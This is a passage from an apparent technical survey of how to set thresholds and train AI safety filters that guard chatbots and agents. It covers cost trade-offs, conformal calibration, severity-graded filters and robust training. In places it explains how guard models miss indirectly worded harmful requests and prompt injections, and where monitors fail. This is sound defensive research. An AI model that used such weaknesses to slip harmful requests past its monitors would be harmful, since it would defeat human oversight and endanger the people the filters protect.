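| Second | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| Third | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Fourth | 1 | 2 | 0 |

To catch as many harmful requests as possible, the team would assign two batches to health, two to software and one to pathogens. It would miss 21 requests, four of them about pathogens, causing 4,107 points of harm. To prevent as much harm as possible, the team would assign three batches to pathogens, two to software and none to health. It would then miss 51 requests, but the harm would fall to 1,140 points.

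With small enough steps, the best plan has a simple property. Suppose the team tightens the filter slightly in subject *i*, where a miss does *vᵢ* points of harm and the requests at the threshold have a probability *pᵢ* of being harmful. The harm it prevents per extra wrongful block is

vᵢ · pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)

If this comes to 50 points for pathogens and 1 point for health, moving one wrongful block from health to pathogens prevents 49 points of harm at no cost to the budget. The team can keep making such swaps until every subject gives the same value, λ. Subjects where the filter has already run out of useful blocks, or where even the first one isn't worth making, are exceptions. Solving for *pᵢ* gives

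pᵢ = λ / (λ + vᵢ)

This is the cost-weighted threshold again, with λ as the weight given to a wrongful block. A team with a fixed budget has therefore chosen a value for λ, even if it didn't mean to. In the table, the last batch worth blocking prevents 5 points of harm per wrongful block and the next best would prevent 2, so λ lies between 2 and 5. If λ is 4 points, the thresholds are 80 percent for health, 29 percent for software and 0.4 percent for pathogens. A single threshold for the whole product would be wrong for at least two of the three.

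### Sending uncertain cases to a reviewer

A filter can also refer a request to a person or a slower model. Ray traces this option to a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970. If a review costs *r* and the reviewer is always right, the policy with the lowest expected cost is to pass a request when p < r / C_miss, block it when p > 1 − r / C_block, and refer everything in between.

*From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a policy of passing, blocking or referring requests for review, with costs of 1 for a wrongful block, 100 for a miss and 0.5 for a review. With a perfect reviewer, the filter should pass requests that have less than a 0.5 percent chance of being harmful, block those above 50 percent and refer the rest. If a review cost more than 0.99, referring a request would never lower the expected cost.

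Lan and colleagues ran 47,611 test inputs, mostly prompt injections, through Meta's Prompt Guard 2 or Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for any yes-or-no question a developer poses. Uncertain cases went to GPT-5.5, which was far from a perfect reviewer. To keep misses at or below 1 percent, each filter had to refer more than 91.8 percent of all inputs to GPT-5.5, and each combination still blocked 41 to 46 percent of the harmless ones. Lan and colleagues had set GPT-5.5 to miss as little as possible, and it blocked 98.6 percent of the harmless inputs in their tuning data. Accepting a penalty of 0.5 to consult such a reviewer is a waste, since the filter could block everything itself without that penalty.

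By Lan and colleagues' cost figures, these policies cost about 1.35 to 1.39 per input, while blocking every input would have cost 0.12. The difference is mainly because 88 percent of the inputs were attacks, and Lan and colleagues warn against applying the costs to ordinary traffic.

*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) compared two ways of setting thresholds on Jev's score, using 720 harmful and 250 harmless prompts. With a single threshold of 0.5, the assistant answered 17 harmful prompts and refused 27 harmless ones. The second setup passed prompts scoring below 0.3, blocked those at 0.9 or above, and had the assistant draft answers to the rest, which Jev checked before release. With this setup, the assistant answered 40 harmful prompts and refused 10 harmless ones, and Jev checked only 79 answers.

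Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad each error is and what share of requests are harmful. The second policy has 23 more misses and 17 fewer wrongful blocks on the test prompts, so it is better there only if a miss is less than about three quarters as bad as a wrongful block. If the error rates stayed the same but only 1 in 100 requests were harmful, it would be better as long as a miss was less than about 210 times as bad as a wrongful block.

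### Capping misses when nobody can price them

Some teams can't say how many wrongful blocks are as bad as one miss. They can instead choose the highest miss rate they will accept and block as few harmless requests as possible within that limit. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson solved this problem in 1933. In their solution, the team divides how often harmful requests receive each score by how often harmless requests receive it. The team then blocks the requests with the highest ratios first and works downward until the miss rate falls to the limit.

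Ray builds on their result with a frontier theorem for filters. Let roc(β) be the lowest wrongful block rate that any rule or combination of rules can achieve with a miss rate of at most β, given what the filter can observe. Better information can lower roc(β) but never raise it. The theorem assumes that blocking doesn't change what people request next.

Ray checks the calculations on a synthetic filter whose scores follow two bell curves, centered on 0 for harmless requests and 2.5 for harmful ones, each with a standard deviation of 1. With this filter, a team that caps misses at 10 percent of harmful requests must block 11 percent of harmless ones. A cap of 1 percent raises that to 43 percent, and a cap of 0.1 percent raises it to 72 percent.

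A cap still implies a price. If a share π of all requests is harmful, the expected cost per request is

π · β · C_miss + (1 − π) · roc(β) · C_block

This is lowest where the frontier's slope satisfies

−roc′(β) = π · C_miss / ((1 − π) · C_block)

A team that knows the slope at its cap can therefore work out how much worse than a wrongful block a miss must be for that cap to be best. On Ray's synthetic filter, with 1 request in 100 harmful, a miss must be about 107 times as bad for a cap of 10 percent and about 1,460 times as bad for a cap of 1 percent. Choosing a cap may be easier than choosing one of these ratios, but it still commits the team to one.

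### A certificate that blocking everything can satisfy

In practice a team has only a sample of harmful requests and doesn't know the exact frontier. Ray's certificate uses conformal calibration, a method for choosing a threshold from a sample with a guarantee attached. For a single decision, it works like this:

1. Score *n* known harmful requests and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
2. Multiply *n* + 1 by δ, the highest acceptable miss rate, and round down to get *k*.
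3. Use the *k*-th lowest score as the threshold. If *k* is 0, block everything.

If the next harmful request comes from the same source as the sample, its score is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the ranking. The filter misses the request only if its score falls below the *k*-th lowest score in the sample. The probability of this is at most *k* / (*n* + 1), which is no more than δ.

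With 17 examples and a cap of 5 percent, 18 × 0.05 is 0.9, so *k* is 0. Only blocking everything is sure to satisfy the cap, because even a threshold at the lowest score in the sample would leave a 1 in 18 chance, which is more than 5 percent, that the next harmful request scored lower.

Ray had this problem with AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on AI agents. It contains 35 malicious goals, and he used about half of them at a time for calibration. At a cap of 5 percent, the procedure blocked everything for all 23 models he tried as filters. At 10 percent, Google's Gemma-2-9B missed about 1 percent of the attacks but blocked 78 percent of the harmless tasks.

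More examples solve the problem, but strict caps require many. A cap of 0.01 percent takes at least 9,999 harmful examples, which few teams will have for pathogens. If an agent takes 20 steps per task and the team calibrates step by step, the team has to divide the cap by 20, so a 5 percent cap becomes 0.25 percent per step and takes 399 examples. The guarantee also covers only the overall rate of misses, so a filter could meet a 5 percent cap with every miss on pathogens unless the team calibrated each subject separately. The guarantee no longer holds once attackers write requests unlike those in the sample.

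### When a filter is worth obeying

In Ray's tests, Llama Guard 3, an earlier version of Meta's filter, performed very differently on different kinds of requests. The filter outputs only "safe" or "unsafe", so there is no score threshold to adjust. In Ray's set of 60 agent actions, it caught 85 percent of the violations and wrongly blocked 9 percent of the harmless actions. On AgentDojo, it caught only 54 percent of the injected goals, and its rate of wrongful blocks was 10 percent. The 31-point gap in catch rates is wide, though both samples are small.

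The cost rule helps to interpret these figures. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that try to predict harmful behavior, gives the probability that a flagged item really is harmful as

π · Se / (π · Se + (1 − π)(1 − Sp))

where *Se* is the share of harmful items the filter catches and *Sp* is the share of harmless items it passes. Suppose 1 action in 100 is harmful. At the rates from Ray's own set, a flagged action has an 8.7 percent chance of being harmful, so blocking it pays only if a miss costs more than about 10 wrongful blocks. An action that the filter passes still has a 0.17 percent chance of being harmful. If a miss costs more than about 600 wrongful blocks, the owners should block those too, and then they have no use for the filter.

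On these assumptions, Llama Guard 3 is useful only when a miss is between about 10 and 600 times as bad as a wrongful block. At the AgentDojo rates, the range narrows to about 18 to 194. Below the range it is better to allow everything, and above it to block everything.

### Default settings and F1 scores

Many thresholds in use were set without calculating what each error costs. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025), a test of filters in Southeast Asian languages, gives 0.5 as the usual default. In Lan and colleagues' experiment, Jev missed 65 percent of the attacks at that threshold, and the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 missed 93 percent.

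Researchers who do tune the threshold often maximize the F1 score:

F1 = 2 · caught / (2 · caught + wrongful blocks + misses)

F1 gives a miss and a wrongful block the same weight and ignores severity. Tasawong and colleagues found that it peaked at a threshold of around 0.1 for the filters ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3. For Jev, Cognetti and Krishnamachari found a peak at 0.60 when they scored only its sorting of prompts, and at 0.74 when they scored the whole system with a related measure that averages F1 over harmful and harmless prompts. A team that followed F1 would therefore make some filters stricter than the default and others more lenient, regardless of how much a miss matters. Cognetti and Krishnamachari caution that the setting with the best F1 may not let the fewest harmful answers through at an acceptable refusal rate.

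In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) trained a toxic-text filter based on the language model BERT and tested it on 100 harmful and 100 harmless items.

| Threshold | F1 | Misses | Wrongful blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0.90 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.13 | 0.77 | 0 | 59 |

The lower threshold has the worse F1. It avoids 14 misses but adds 53 wrongful blocks, so on this balanced sample it is the better choice if a miss is more than 3.8 times as harmful as a wrongful block. In traffic with 1 harmful item in 100, a miss would have to be more than about 375 times as harmful.

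The zero in the table is somewhat suspect because Kezins and colleagues set the lower threshold at the lowest score among those same 100 harmful items. Other known harmful prompts in their data scored between 0.002 and 0.07 and would have passed the filter. Their strongest filter, trained on Llama-3.1-8B, missed none of the 100 harmful items and wrongly blocked only 3 harmless ones, so choosing its threshold involved much less of a trade-off.

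The F-beta score, a variant of F1 that *AlignTree* (2025) uses to set the threshold of a jailbreak defense, counts a miss β² times as much as a wrongful block. This improves on F1 if designers choose β based on how much harm each error does, but with one β for all subjects, a missed pathogen request still counts the same as any other miss.

### Scores that are not probabilities

The cost rule needs a calibrated score, meaning that among requests with a score of 5 percent, about 5 percent are harmful. Filters' scores are often not calibrated. In Lan and colleagues' test, the attacks that the larger Prompt Guard 2 missed had an average score of about 1 percent, which rates them as almost certainly harmless. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard are among the most accurate filters at sorting requests, but that their confidence is less reliable than that of the filter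 the paper introduces.

Some filters leave almost no room to adjust the threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a filter that writes out its reasoning before its verdict, and 99.8 percent of its scores were 0 or 1. When the researchers limited wrongful blocks to 1 percent, the filter caught only about a tenth as much harmful content as it did without the limit.

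A partial remedy is to stop treating the score as a probability and find the threshold by experiment. Elkan recommends this for classifiers that rank cases correctly but give wrong probabilities. A team can compute the total cost of its errors at each threshold on a labeled sample and pick the threshold with the lowest total. This won't fix a filter that ranks attacks below harmless requests. Lan and colleagues rescaled Prompt Guard 2's scores, which raised the average score of the missed attacks to 29 percent, but the filter still missed all of them at a threshold of 0.5.

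### Not knowing how many requests are harmful

The labeled sample must also contain the right share of harmful requests. Training sets often hold far more than real traffic does, and Elkan derived a correction for the difference. If *b* is the share in the training data and *b′* the share in real traffic, then, in terms of odds,

true odds = odds from the score × [b′ / (1 − b′)] / [b / (1 − b)]

A filter may be well calibrated on a training set that was half harmful but used where only 1 request in 100 is harmful. A score of 0.5 then means a 1 percent probability of harm, so using the default threshold of 0.5 means treating a miss as 99 times as bad as a wrongful block, rather than equally bad. To act at a true probability of 5 percent, the team has to set the threshold at 0.84. If only 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, a score of 0.5 means 0.1 percent. Misjudging the share of harmful requests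 by a factor of ten therefore does about as much damage as misjudging how bad a miss is by a factor of ten, and companies may know little more about the share of harmful requests than about how bad a miss is.

The correction assumes that only the proportions change and that harmful requests look the same. Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, tested a case where they look different. They set three filters to flag 1 percent of harmless chat messages, then gave them instructions for a kitchen robot, such as putting cream cheese in a bowl to make a dog sick. When the instructions only implied the harm, the filters flagged between 0 and 6 percent of them, although human readers recognized the intent in 82 percent. The filters flagged none of the harmless robot instructions, though their thresholds were meant to allow 1 percent. After Karne and Balaji reset the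 thresholds on robot instructions, most filters had to flag about 10 percent of the harmless ones to stop half of the harmful runs.

Updating a model can also change a threshold's effect, because the new version may score the same requests differently. *ConformalGuard* (2026), which uses conformal calibration to cap wrongful blocks instead of misses, recommends recalibrating after any change to the model or its prompt. In one of its tests, the cap reduced the rate of wrongful blocks from 4.0 to 0.8 percent but also reduced the share of harmful items caught by 6.3 percentage points. If 2 percent of the traffic were harmful, the cap would be worthwhile only if a miss did less than about 25 times as much harm as a wrongful block.

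### Catastrophic costs

For the most dangerous subjects, estimates of how much worse a miss is than a wrongful block may be uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Suppose experts think a missed pathogen request is equally likely to be 100, 10,000 or 1 million times as bad as a wrongful block. The rule uses the average, about 337,000, which gives a threshold of 0.0003 percent, or 3 in a million. The middle estimate alone would give 0.01 percent, or 100 in a million. The highest estimate, which is probably the least reliable, therefore determines nearly the whole result. No filter discussed here can distinguish between those two probabilities.

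Changing the threshold affects only the requests that score between the old value and the new one, so the choice matters less than it first appears. With Llama Guard 3's rates on Ray's own set and 1 harmful action in 100, the decision is to block everything whenever missing a harmful action costs more than about 600 times as much as blocking a harmless one. Experts who disagree about whether that ratio is 1,000 or 1 million would therefore make the same decision. If they disagree about whether it is 100 or 10,000, the decision depends on the answer, and a filter that better separates harmful from harmless actions may be easier to get than a better estimate of the cost.

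The harm from a wrongful block is also uncertain. The formula depends only on the ratio of the two harms, and the subjects where a miss is worst may also be those where an honest person most needs an answer. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse serious help with biological weapons even to someone who is probably doing vaccine research, because the risk of helping an attacker is too high. That policy is sound if the ratio of the harm from a miss to the harm from lost research is greater than the odds that the person is honest. A team that counts every wrongful block as one annoyed customer will reach the same policy without weighing the lost research.

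## Can failures be moved, and not only made more or less frequent?

A filter's threshold sets how high a question must score to be blocked, but it doesn't change how the filter ranks questions. Suppose a filter scores a politely worded question about making nerve gas at 0.2, a harmless chemistry question at 0.4 and a question about picking locks at 0.6. Any threshold low enough to stop the nerve gas question stops the other two as well. Setting a different threshold for each subject helps only if the filter recognizes the subject, and the ranking within each subject stays the same. To stop only the nerve gas question, the team has to change the scores, usually by retraining the filter.

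Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that the harmful requests that filters missed were mostly ones the model would answer. Karne worded each of 647 harmful requests in three ways, from indirect to blunt, without changing its aim. Google's Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of the requests when the wording was blunt and 340 when it was indirect, and filters also flagged fewer of the indirect versions. Llama Guard 3, for example, caught 26 percent of the indirect requests that Gemma refused but only 4 percent of those it answered. Lowering the filters' thresholds did not fix this. Even when the filters wrongly blocked 10 percent of harmless prompts instead of 1 percent, they missed more than a third of the requests that Gemma refused in blunt form but answered in a softer one.

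Retraining had a much larger effect. After Karne trained Qwen3Guard on harmful requests in all three wordings, it caught 98 percent of the harmful requests that Gemma answers, up from 24 percent. But the filter then blocked harmless requests that were phrased indirectly. Adding harmless requests in all three wordings to the training data removed those wrongful blocks, and the filter still caught 89 percent of the harmful ones. Karne also tried adding harmless prompts from a benchmark of questions that models tend to refuse needlessly, but this taught the filter to discount indirect phrasing and erased its gains on other test sets. Retraining can clearly move errors, but it may move them somewhere the team didn't intend.

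Each time a company retrains a safety filter, its failures may move. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a production filter that developers retrain for every new scenario, using examples from that scenario and all earlier ones. Before a new version goes live, the system checks the largest drop in its F1 score on any earlier scenario. This check would reveal a general decline, but a small drop in F1 could still come from a few very harmful misses.

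### Training against selected mistakes

Researchers tried to move errors in image classifiers before they tried it in chatbots. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel an image by changing it too slightly for people to notice. Robust training tries to prevent this, and early versions treated every possible mislabeling as equally bad. In *Cost-Sensitive Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, Zhang and Evans (2018) objected that this uses much of a network's capacity to prevent mistakes that no attacker would benefit from. They proposed listing the harm of each mistake in a cost matrix and training the network against the harmful ones.

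An entry C_jk in the matrix is the cost of an attacker making an image of class *j* pass for class *k*. With ten handwritten digits, there are 90 possible mistakes. One such matrix models a forger who wants to increase the amount on a check. Turning a digit into a larger one costs the square of the difference, so changing a 1 into a 9 costs 64 and changing a 1 into a 2 costs 1. Changing a 9 into a 1 costs nothing.

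The method relies on a guaranteed margin, J(x, k). This is a lower bound on how far the score of the correct class stays ahead of the score of class *k*, whatever permitted change the attacker makes to image *x*. If the margin is positive, no permitted change can cause that mistake. Training then minimizes

average classification loss + α · Σⱼ (1/Nⱼ) Σ_{x in class j} log(1 + Σₖ C_jk · exp(−J(x, k)))

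where Nⱼ is the number of images in class *j*. The first part makes the network classify unaltered images correctly. In the second part, a large positive margin makes exp(−J) almost zero, while a negative margin produces a penalty that grows with the cost. The number α sets how much this penalty counts against ordinary accuracy. When C_jk is 0, the term disappears, and training makes no effort to prevent that mistake.

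Zhang and Evans tested the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In the table, an image counts as unprotected if the network isn't guaranteed to resist the listed mistakes. Real attacks may succeed on fewer images. "Standard" means training that treats all mistakes alike.

| Mistakes to prevent | Unprotected, standard | Unprotected, cost-sensitive | Ordinary error, standard | Ordinary error, cost-sensitive |
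|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 read as 9 | 10.08% | 1.02% | 3.39% | 3.00% |
| 8 read as any other digit | 22.28% | 5.75% | 3.39% | 3.37% |
| Any odd digit misread | 14.45% | 9.97% | 3.39% | 3.30% |
| Frog read as bird | 19.90% | 1.20% | 31.80% | 27.88% |
| Dog read as anything else | 57.20% | 28.90% | 31.80% | 30.69% |

The gains were largest when the list of mistakes was short. For one pair of digits, the unprotected share fell by about 90 percent, but for all 45 mistakes that start from an odd digit, it fell by only about 31 percent. This fits the argument that a network has limited capacity for resisting attacks, which can be concentrated on a few mistakes or divided among many.

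Ordinary accuracy hardly suffered, and in these five cases it improved slightly. The method gave up protection against mistakes assigned zero cost. Without robust training, the network had no guaranteed protection against any of the 90 mistakes on any test image. A network trained only against making digits larger would therefore offer little resistance to a forger who profits from making a digit smaller. The approach depends on predicting which mistakes attackers will want, so an error in the cost matrix leaves a gap in the defense.

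### Larger networks and medical images

Zhang and Evans could apply their method only to small networks. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, extended the idea to larger ones, in work that appeared at a conference in 2025. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. If a share p_A of the copies goes to the winning class and p_B to the runner-up, no change smaller than

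r = (σ / 2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

can alter the answer. Here σ is the amount of noise, and Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a position on the bell curve.

Xin and colleagues compare the winning class with the most common harmful class instead of the runner-up. Suppose σ is 0.5, the correct class wins 60 percent of the copies, a harmless mistake gets 35 percent and a harmful one gets 5 percent. The usual guarantee covers changes up to 0.16, and the guarantee against the harmful mistake covers changes up to 0.47. The classifier is the same in both cases, so this part of the improvement comes from measuring more precisely and moves no errors.

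Their training method then enlarges the guaranteed range for costly mistakes, which does move errors. In a CIFAR-10 test with a single costly mistake, it protected 93.5 percent of the relevant images and classified 80.9 percent of all images correctly. The 2018 method protected 92.4 percent but classified only 61.2 percent correctly. A simpler change, giving the costly images more weight in training, provides much of the benefit. In a test where any misclassification of one class was costly, it raised the share of those images protected from 22.3 percent with the basic smoothing method to 50.6 percent. The full method reached 54.8 percent.

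Xin and colleagues also used photographs of skin lesions, and weighted calling a malignant lesion benign ten times as heavily as the reverse. Their method found 41.3 percent of the malignant lesions, compared with 25.0 percent for the best smoothing method that weighted all errors equally, and overall accuracy was about the same. So the errors moved toward the less serious kind. But the classifier still missed more than half of the malignant lesions, so weighting errors in the training objective doesn't guarantee an acceptable result.

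### Filters that grade harm

A chatbot filter usually learns only two labels, safe and unsafe, so training rewards it as much for catching an insult as for catching bomb-making instructions. Several teams have tried training filters on degrees of harm instead.

*BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) defines four levels of severity for each of 11 topics. Like Microsoft's grades, these levels describe the text of an answer rather than the harm it adds. For privacy, an answer at level 1 discusses the subject, at level 2 gives general instructions, at level 3 gives detailed ones, and at level 4 gives instructions that someone could act on immediately. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers that four filters caught at each level.

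| Filter | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 10.2 | 46.4 | 77.3 | 75.3 |
| WildGuard | 6.5 | 50.0 | 86.0 | 83.4 |
| ShieldGemma | 14.7 | 69.9 | 93.6 | 94.3 |
| BingoGuard | 19.3 | 75.2 | 95.2 | 96.7 |

All four missed mild answers far more often than severe ones. This was partly deliberate for BingoGuard, because Yin and colleagues left level 1 answers out of the training data for the safe-or-unsafe verdict. Including them made results worse on other benchmarks, probably because other policies treat such answers as safe. However, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard caught slightly fewer answers at level 4, the most severe, than at level 3, and Llama Guard 3 missed about a quarter of the level 4 answers.

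*BingoGuard* claims in its abstract that severity training significantly improves detection, but the paper's own comparison doesn't support that. The filter caught 79.2 percent of harmful answers with severity training and 78.9 percent without it. On public benchmarks, the version without it did slightly better. Yin and colleagues gained more, 3.3 points, by replacing some training examples with answers that an earlier version of the filter had missed, which they searched for starting at level 4. These are overall figures, so they might not show a shift from severe misses to mild ones. Still, the filter seems to have learned from the severity labels mainly how to name the level of an answer it had already caught.

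Yin and colleagues also found that a filter's confidence that an answer is unsafe is a poor indicator of its severity. Across 279 questions with several harmful answers each, Llama Guard 3's confidence misordered the answers by severity for 56 questions, and BingoGuard's for 80. A team that raises the threshold to reduce wrongful blocks may therefore release a severe answer while still blocking a mild one.

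In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) addressed this by training the score itself. Their filter gives each prompt or answer a severity from 0 to 100, and a customer sets the threshold to suit how strict the product should be. They tested it under three policies. The strictest counts everything above "benign" as unsafe, while the loosest counts only "high" and "extreme". Under the loosest policy, FlexGuard scored an F1 of 78 on prompts and Qwen3Guard scored 67, even though both had thresholds tuned for that policy.

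A better threshold can't explain that gap, so FlexGuard probably ranks prompts better. A comparison within the paper supports this. The same underlying model, trained only on safe and unsafe labels, averaged an F1 of 64 across the three policies, compared with 82 for the full method. Here graded training seems to have changed which prompts the model gets wrong.

Whether it reduced the worst misses is less clear. The loosest policy has 500 harmful prompts in the test, half of them high and half extreme. An F1 of 78 could mean 109 misses and 109 wrongful blocks, and the score would be the same if every miss were extreme or none were. The training reward doesn't favor caution, either. It combines a point for the right category with a term for the score,

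2 − 4 · |predicted score − target score| / largest possible error

This term gives the same reward, −1.56, for scoring a prompt of severity 90 as 10 and for scoring a prompt of severity 10 as 90. A team that considers the first mistake much worse would have to penalize it more heavily in the reward, as Zhang and Evans did with their cost matrix.

The targets have errors of their own. They came from another language model, Doubao-1.6-Pro, whose labels for prompts matched those of human annotators about 70 percent of the time before a correction and 72 percent after. Its scores rose fairly consistently with the severity that people assigned, so the targets are good enough for a general ranking. A team that cares most about a few extreme requests would want people to check those.

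Some adjustable filters don't change the ranking. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a platform where customers choose, for each request, which categories of harm to look for and how much confidence is required before the filter acts. The confidence setting is an ordinary threshold. Turning off a category does move errors, but crudely, because it lets through every harmful request that belongs only to that category.

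Some filters may already fail more often in milder cases without being designed to. *Poly-Guard* (2025) used categories based on the EU's AI Act and found that attacks got past filters less often in high-severity categories than in low-severity ones. This is encouraging, but the result is for whole categories, and one category can contain both trivial and disastrous requests.

### How far errors spread

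Training can move errors, but there is a limit to how well it can isolate them. Suppose every input is a point in a space with many dimensions, and each coordinate follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A filter errs on 1 percent of inputs. An attacker can shift an input by a distance of up to *r*. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Christer Borell and, independently, Vladimir Sudakov and Boris Tsirelson proved in the 1970s, gives the smallest possible share of inputs from which the attacker can reach an error:

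Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r)

*p* is the share of inputs on which the filter errs, and Φ(x) is the share of the bell curve that lies below *x*. The set that achieves this minimum is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. A half-space with 1 percent of the inputs begins 2.33 standard deviations from the center. If the attacker can move an input by 1 standard deviation, they can push any input beyond 1.33 into the half-space, and 9 percent of inputs lie beyond 1.33.

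| Where the errors are | No change | Change of 1 | Change of 2 | Change of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half-space, 1% | 1% | 9% | 37% | 75% |
| Two opposite half-spaces, 0.5% each | 1% | 12% | 56% | 100% |
| One half-space, 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.3% | 4% | 24% |

A change of 3 is small when there are 10,000 dimensions, because a typical input is about 100 from the center. The second row shows that scattered errors are easier to reach than the same number of errors in one place.

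Mahloujifar and colleagues proved a related theorem that no classifier with a constant error rate can resist all attacks in spaces of this kind. Zhang and Evans cited it as a reason to stop trying to prevent every mistake. The inequality limits how small the reachable share can be, but a designer can still choose the kind of errors. If the whole 1 percent consists of questions about lock-picking, an attacker who reaches it gains little.

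The same inequality applies to severe misses alone. If they make up only 0.01 percent of inputs, an attacker who can move by 3 can still reach one from at least 24 percent of inputs. That is much better than 75 percent, but the figure falls to zero only if the filter has no severe misses. The inequality doesn't rule out such a filter. One way to get closer to it is to turn severe misses into wrongful blocks, which don't help an attacker. A safety margin does this by deliberately blocking a band of requests that are probably harmless.

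### From Gaussian space to sentences

These percentages shouldn't be applied to a chatbot. Nobody has shown that prompts follow bell curves, and there is no agreed way to measure the distance between two prompts. Adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while Karne's rewrites changed much of the wording and kept the aim. Attackers also have no reason to limit themselves to small changes, because a prompt only has to get a useful answer, whereas an image has to look the same after an attack.

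Kezins and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by working with the vectors inside a filter, where distances are well defined. They ran 10,000 known toxic texts through each of three filters and drew boxes around the resulting points. Since the last step of each filter is a weighted sum, they could calculate the lowest score anywhere in a box by checking a single corner. In every setup they tried, with one box or several, the boxed region included points that the filter would pass.

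It is unclear how much that matters, because a point in a box need not correspond to any text, and Kezins and colleagues could not turn the points back into prompts. The boxes also fit poorly in some cases. For the filter based on Llama-3.1-8B, a single box contained only 23 percent of new toxic texts. When they replaced the boxes with bell-shaped clusters, they could certify 90 percent of the harm as caught for the GPT-2 filter, 80 percent for the Llama filter and 55 percent for the BERT filter. BERT reached 100 percent only with an extremely cautious threshold, low enough to catch every harmful text in the test set.

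One of Karne's experiments suggests that the picture of a flat boundary is partly right for these vectors. Karne calculated the average difference between the vectors of indirect and blunt requests inside Qwen3Guard, and added it to the vectors of indirect requests without changing their text. Among requests Gemma would answer, the share that the filter flagged rose from 26 to 100 percent. A shift calculated from harmless requests worked nearly as well. The filter's misses thus lay largely in one direction, which reflected wording much more than harm.

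### Smoothing, restricting and monitoring

*The Defense Trilemma* proves that a continuous prompt-rewriting filter fails somewhere on the boundary between safe and unsafe. It ends with four pieces of advice, each of which affects the failure set differently: make the boundary shallow, make harm vary more smoothly, reduce the number of input dimensions, and monitor the boundary.

On a smoother surface, harm changes less from one prompt to the next, so *L*, the most it can change per unit of distance, is smaller. *The Engineering Prescription*, a longer version of the advice on the project's website, says that this narrows the band of prompts near the boundary. The paper proves nearly the opposite. On a line, the prompts whose harm is below the limit by at most ε cover a length of at least ε/(2L). For ε = 0.1, that minimum is 0.05 when *L* is 1 and 0.5 when *L* is 0.1. Smoothing narrows the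 range of harm scores close to any one boundary prompt, but it puts more prompts near the limit.

Smoothing also doesn't necessarily shrink the region where prompts must stay unsafe under the theorem. If a developer could halve the amount by which every prompt's harm differs from the limit, both sides of the inequality that defines the region would shrink by the same factor. The same prompts would remain unsafe, but their answers would exceed the limit by half as much, which would be a worthwhile reduction in severity. A smooth surface alone doesn't show that a model is safe. Among the models the paper discusses, Llama-3-8B had an almost flat surface because nearly everything was harmful, with 93.9 percent of its cells unsafe. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had a rugged surface, with 64.3 percent of its cells unsafe.

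Reducing the number of dimensions means restricting what people can enter, with fixed formats, fewer settings or shorter texts. The argument for it is that fewer dimensions leave less to search. A grid with 25 steps in each direction has 625 cells in two dimensions and about 95 trillion in ten, although, according to the paper, a defense that generalizes from examples doesn't have to check every cell. Restricting inputs can still remove failures, because nobody can send a harmful prompt that the form doesn't accept. It also removes harmless uses, so it suits a tax form better than a general assistant.

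Monitoring does not move failures, but it helps the team respond sooner. The proposed warning signal is a prompt's distance to the boundary, which is at least |f(x) − τ| / L for a prompt with harm f(x) and a limit τ. In the paper's largest test, on gpt-3.5-turbo, L was 23.63. For a prompt with harm 0.3 and a limit of 0.5, the guaranteed minimum distance is then only 0.008, about a fifth of the distance between neighboring cells, which is too small to give much warning. Live monitoring would also require a reliable harm score for every prompt, and a team that had one would already have a much better filter.

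### When a shallow boundary is only a new label

A shallow boundary is one where answers at the limit do little harm. The paper's example is OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, whose most harmful answers scored exactly 0.50. With the limit at 0.50, no prompt counts as unsafe, so the theorem doesn't apply and the paper predicts no failure. But in a live run with the limit at 0.30, 7 of the 14 scored cells were unsafe. The paper reports that the theorem predicted all seven correctly, but the run used no defense, so the match was guaranteed, as it was for gpt-3.5-turbo.

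The two results differ because of where the researchers set the limit. Lowering it from 0.50 to 0.30 didn't change how harmful any answer was, and raising it back wouldn't either. A limit below the highest observed harm score leaves at least one unsafe prompt, so *The Engineering Prescription* has it backward when it suggests that designers can get the same result as GPT-5-mini by choosing such a limit. A limit at or above that score removes the unsafe region, but only by counting the model's worst observed answer as acceptable.

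Lowering the limit can reduce harm if a filter enforces it. On the earlier line of prompts, where harm rises steadily from 0 to 1, a filter could rewrite every prompt at or above the limit into one no more harmful than the limit. Lowering the limit from 0.5 to 0.3 would then reduce the harm of the worst possible answer from 0.5 to 0.3. But the filter would also have to rewrite the prompts between 0.3 and 0.5, a fifth of the line, which it previously left alone. Without a filter, the worst answer has a harm of 1 wherever the limit is.

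Training the model differently can also make the boundary shallow. At the same limit of 0.50, gpt-3.5-turbo had 66 unsafe cells out of 82 and GPT-5-mini had none. If the judging model graded both consistently, GPT-5-mini gives less harmful answers, although its live run covered only 14 of the grid's 625 cells. Comparing two models at the same limit can reveal this kind of improvement, unlike comparing one model at two limits.

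Even then, someone has to decide whether an answer at the limit is harmless. *The Defense Trilemma* recommends a limit at which the model gives "a polite refusal", but a score of 0.50 from another language model doesn't show that the answer is a refusal. The paper gives no examples of answers scored 0.30 or 0.50, so the seven cells could be trivial lapses or usable instructions.

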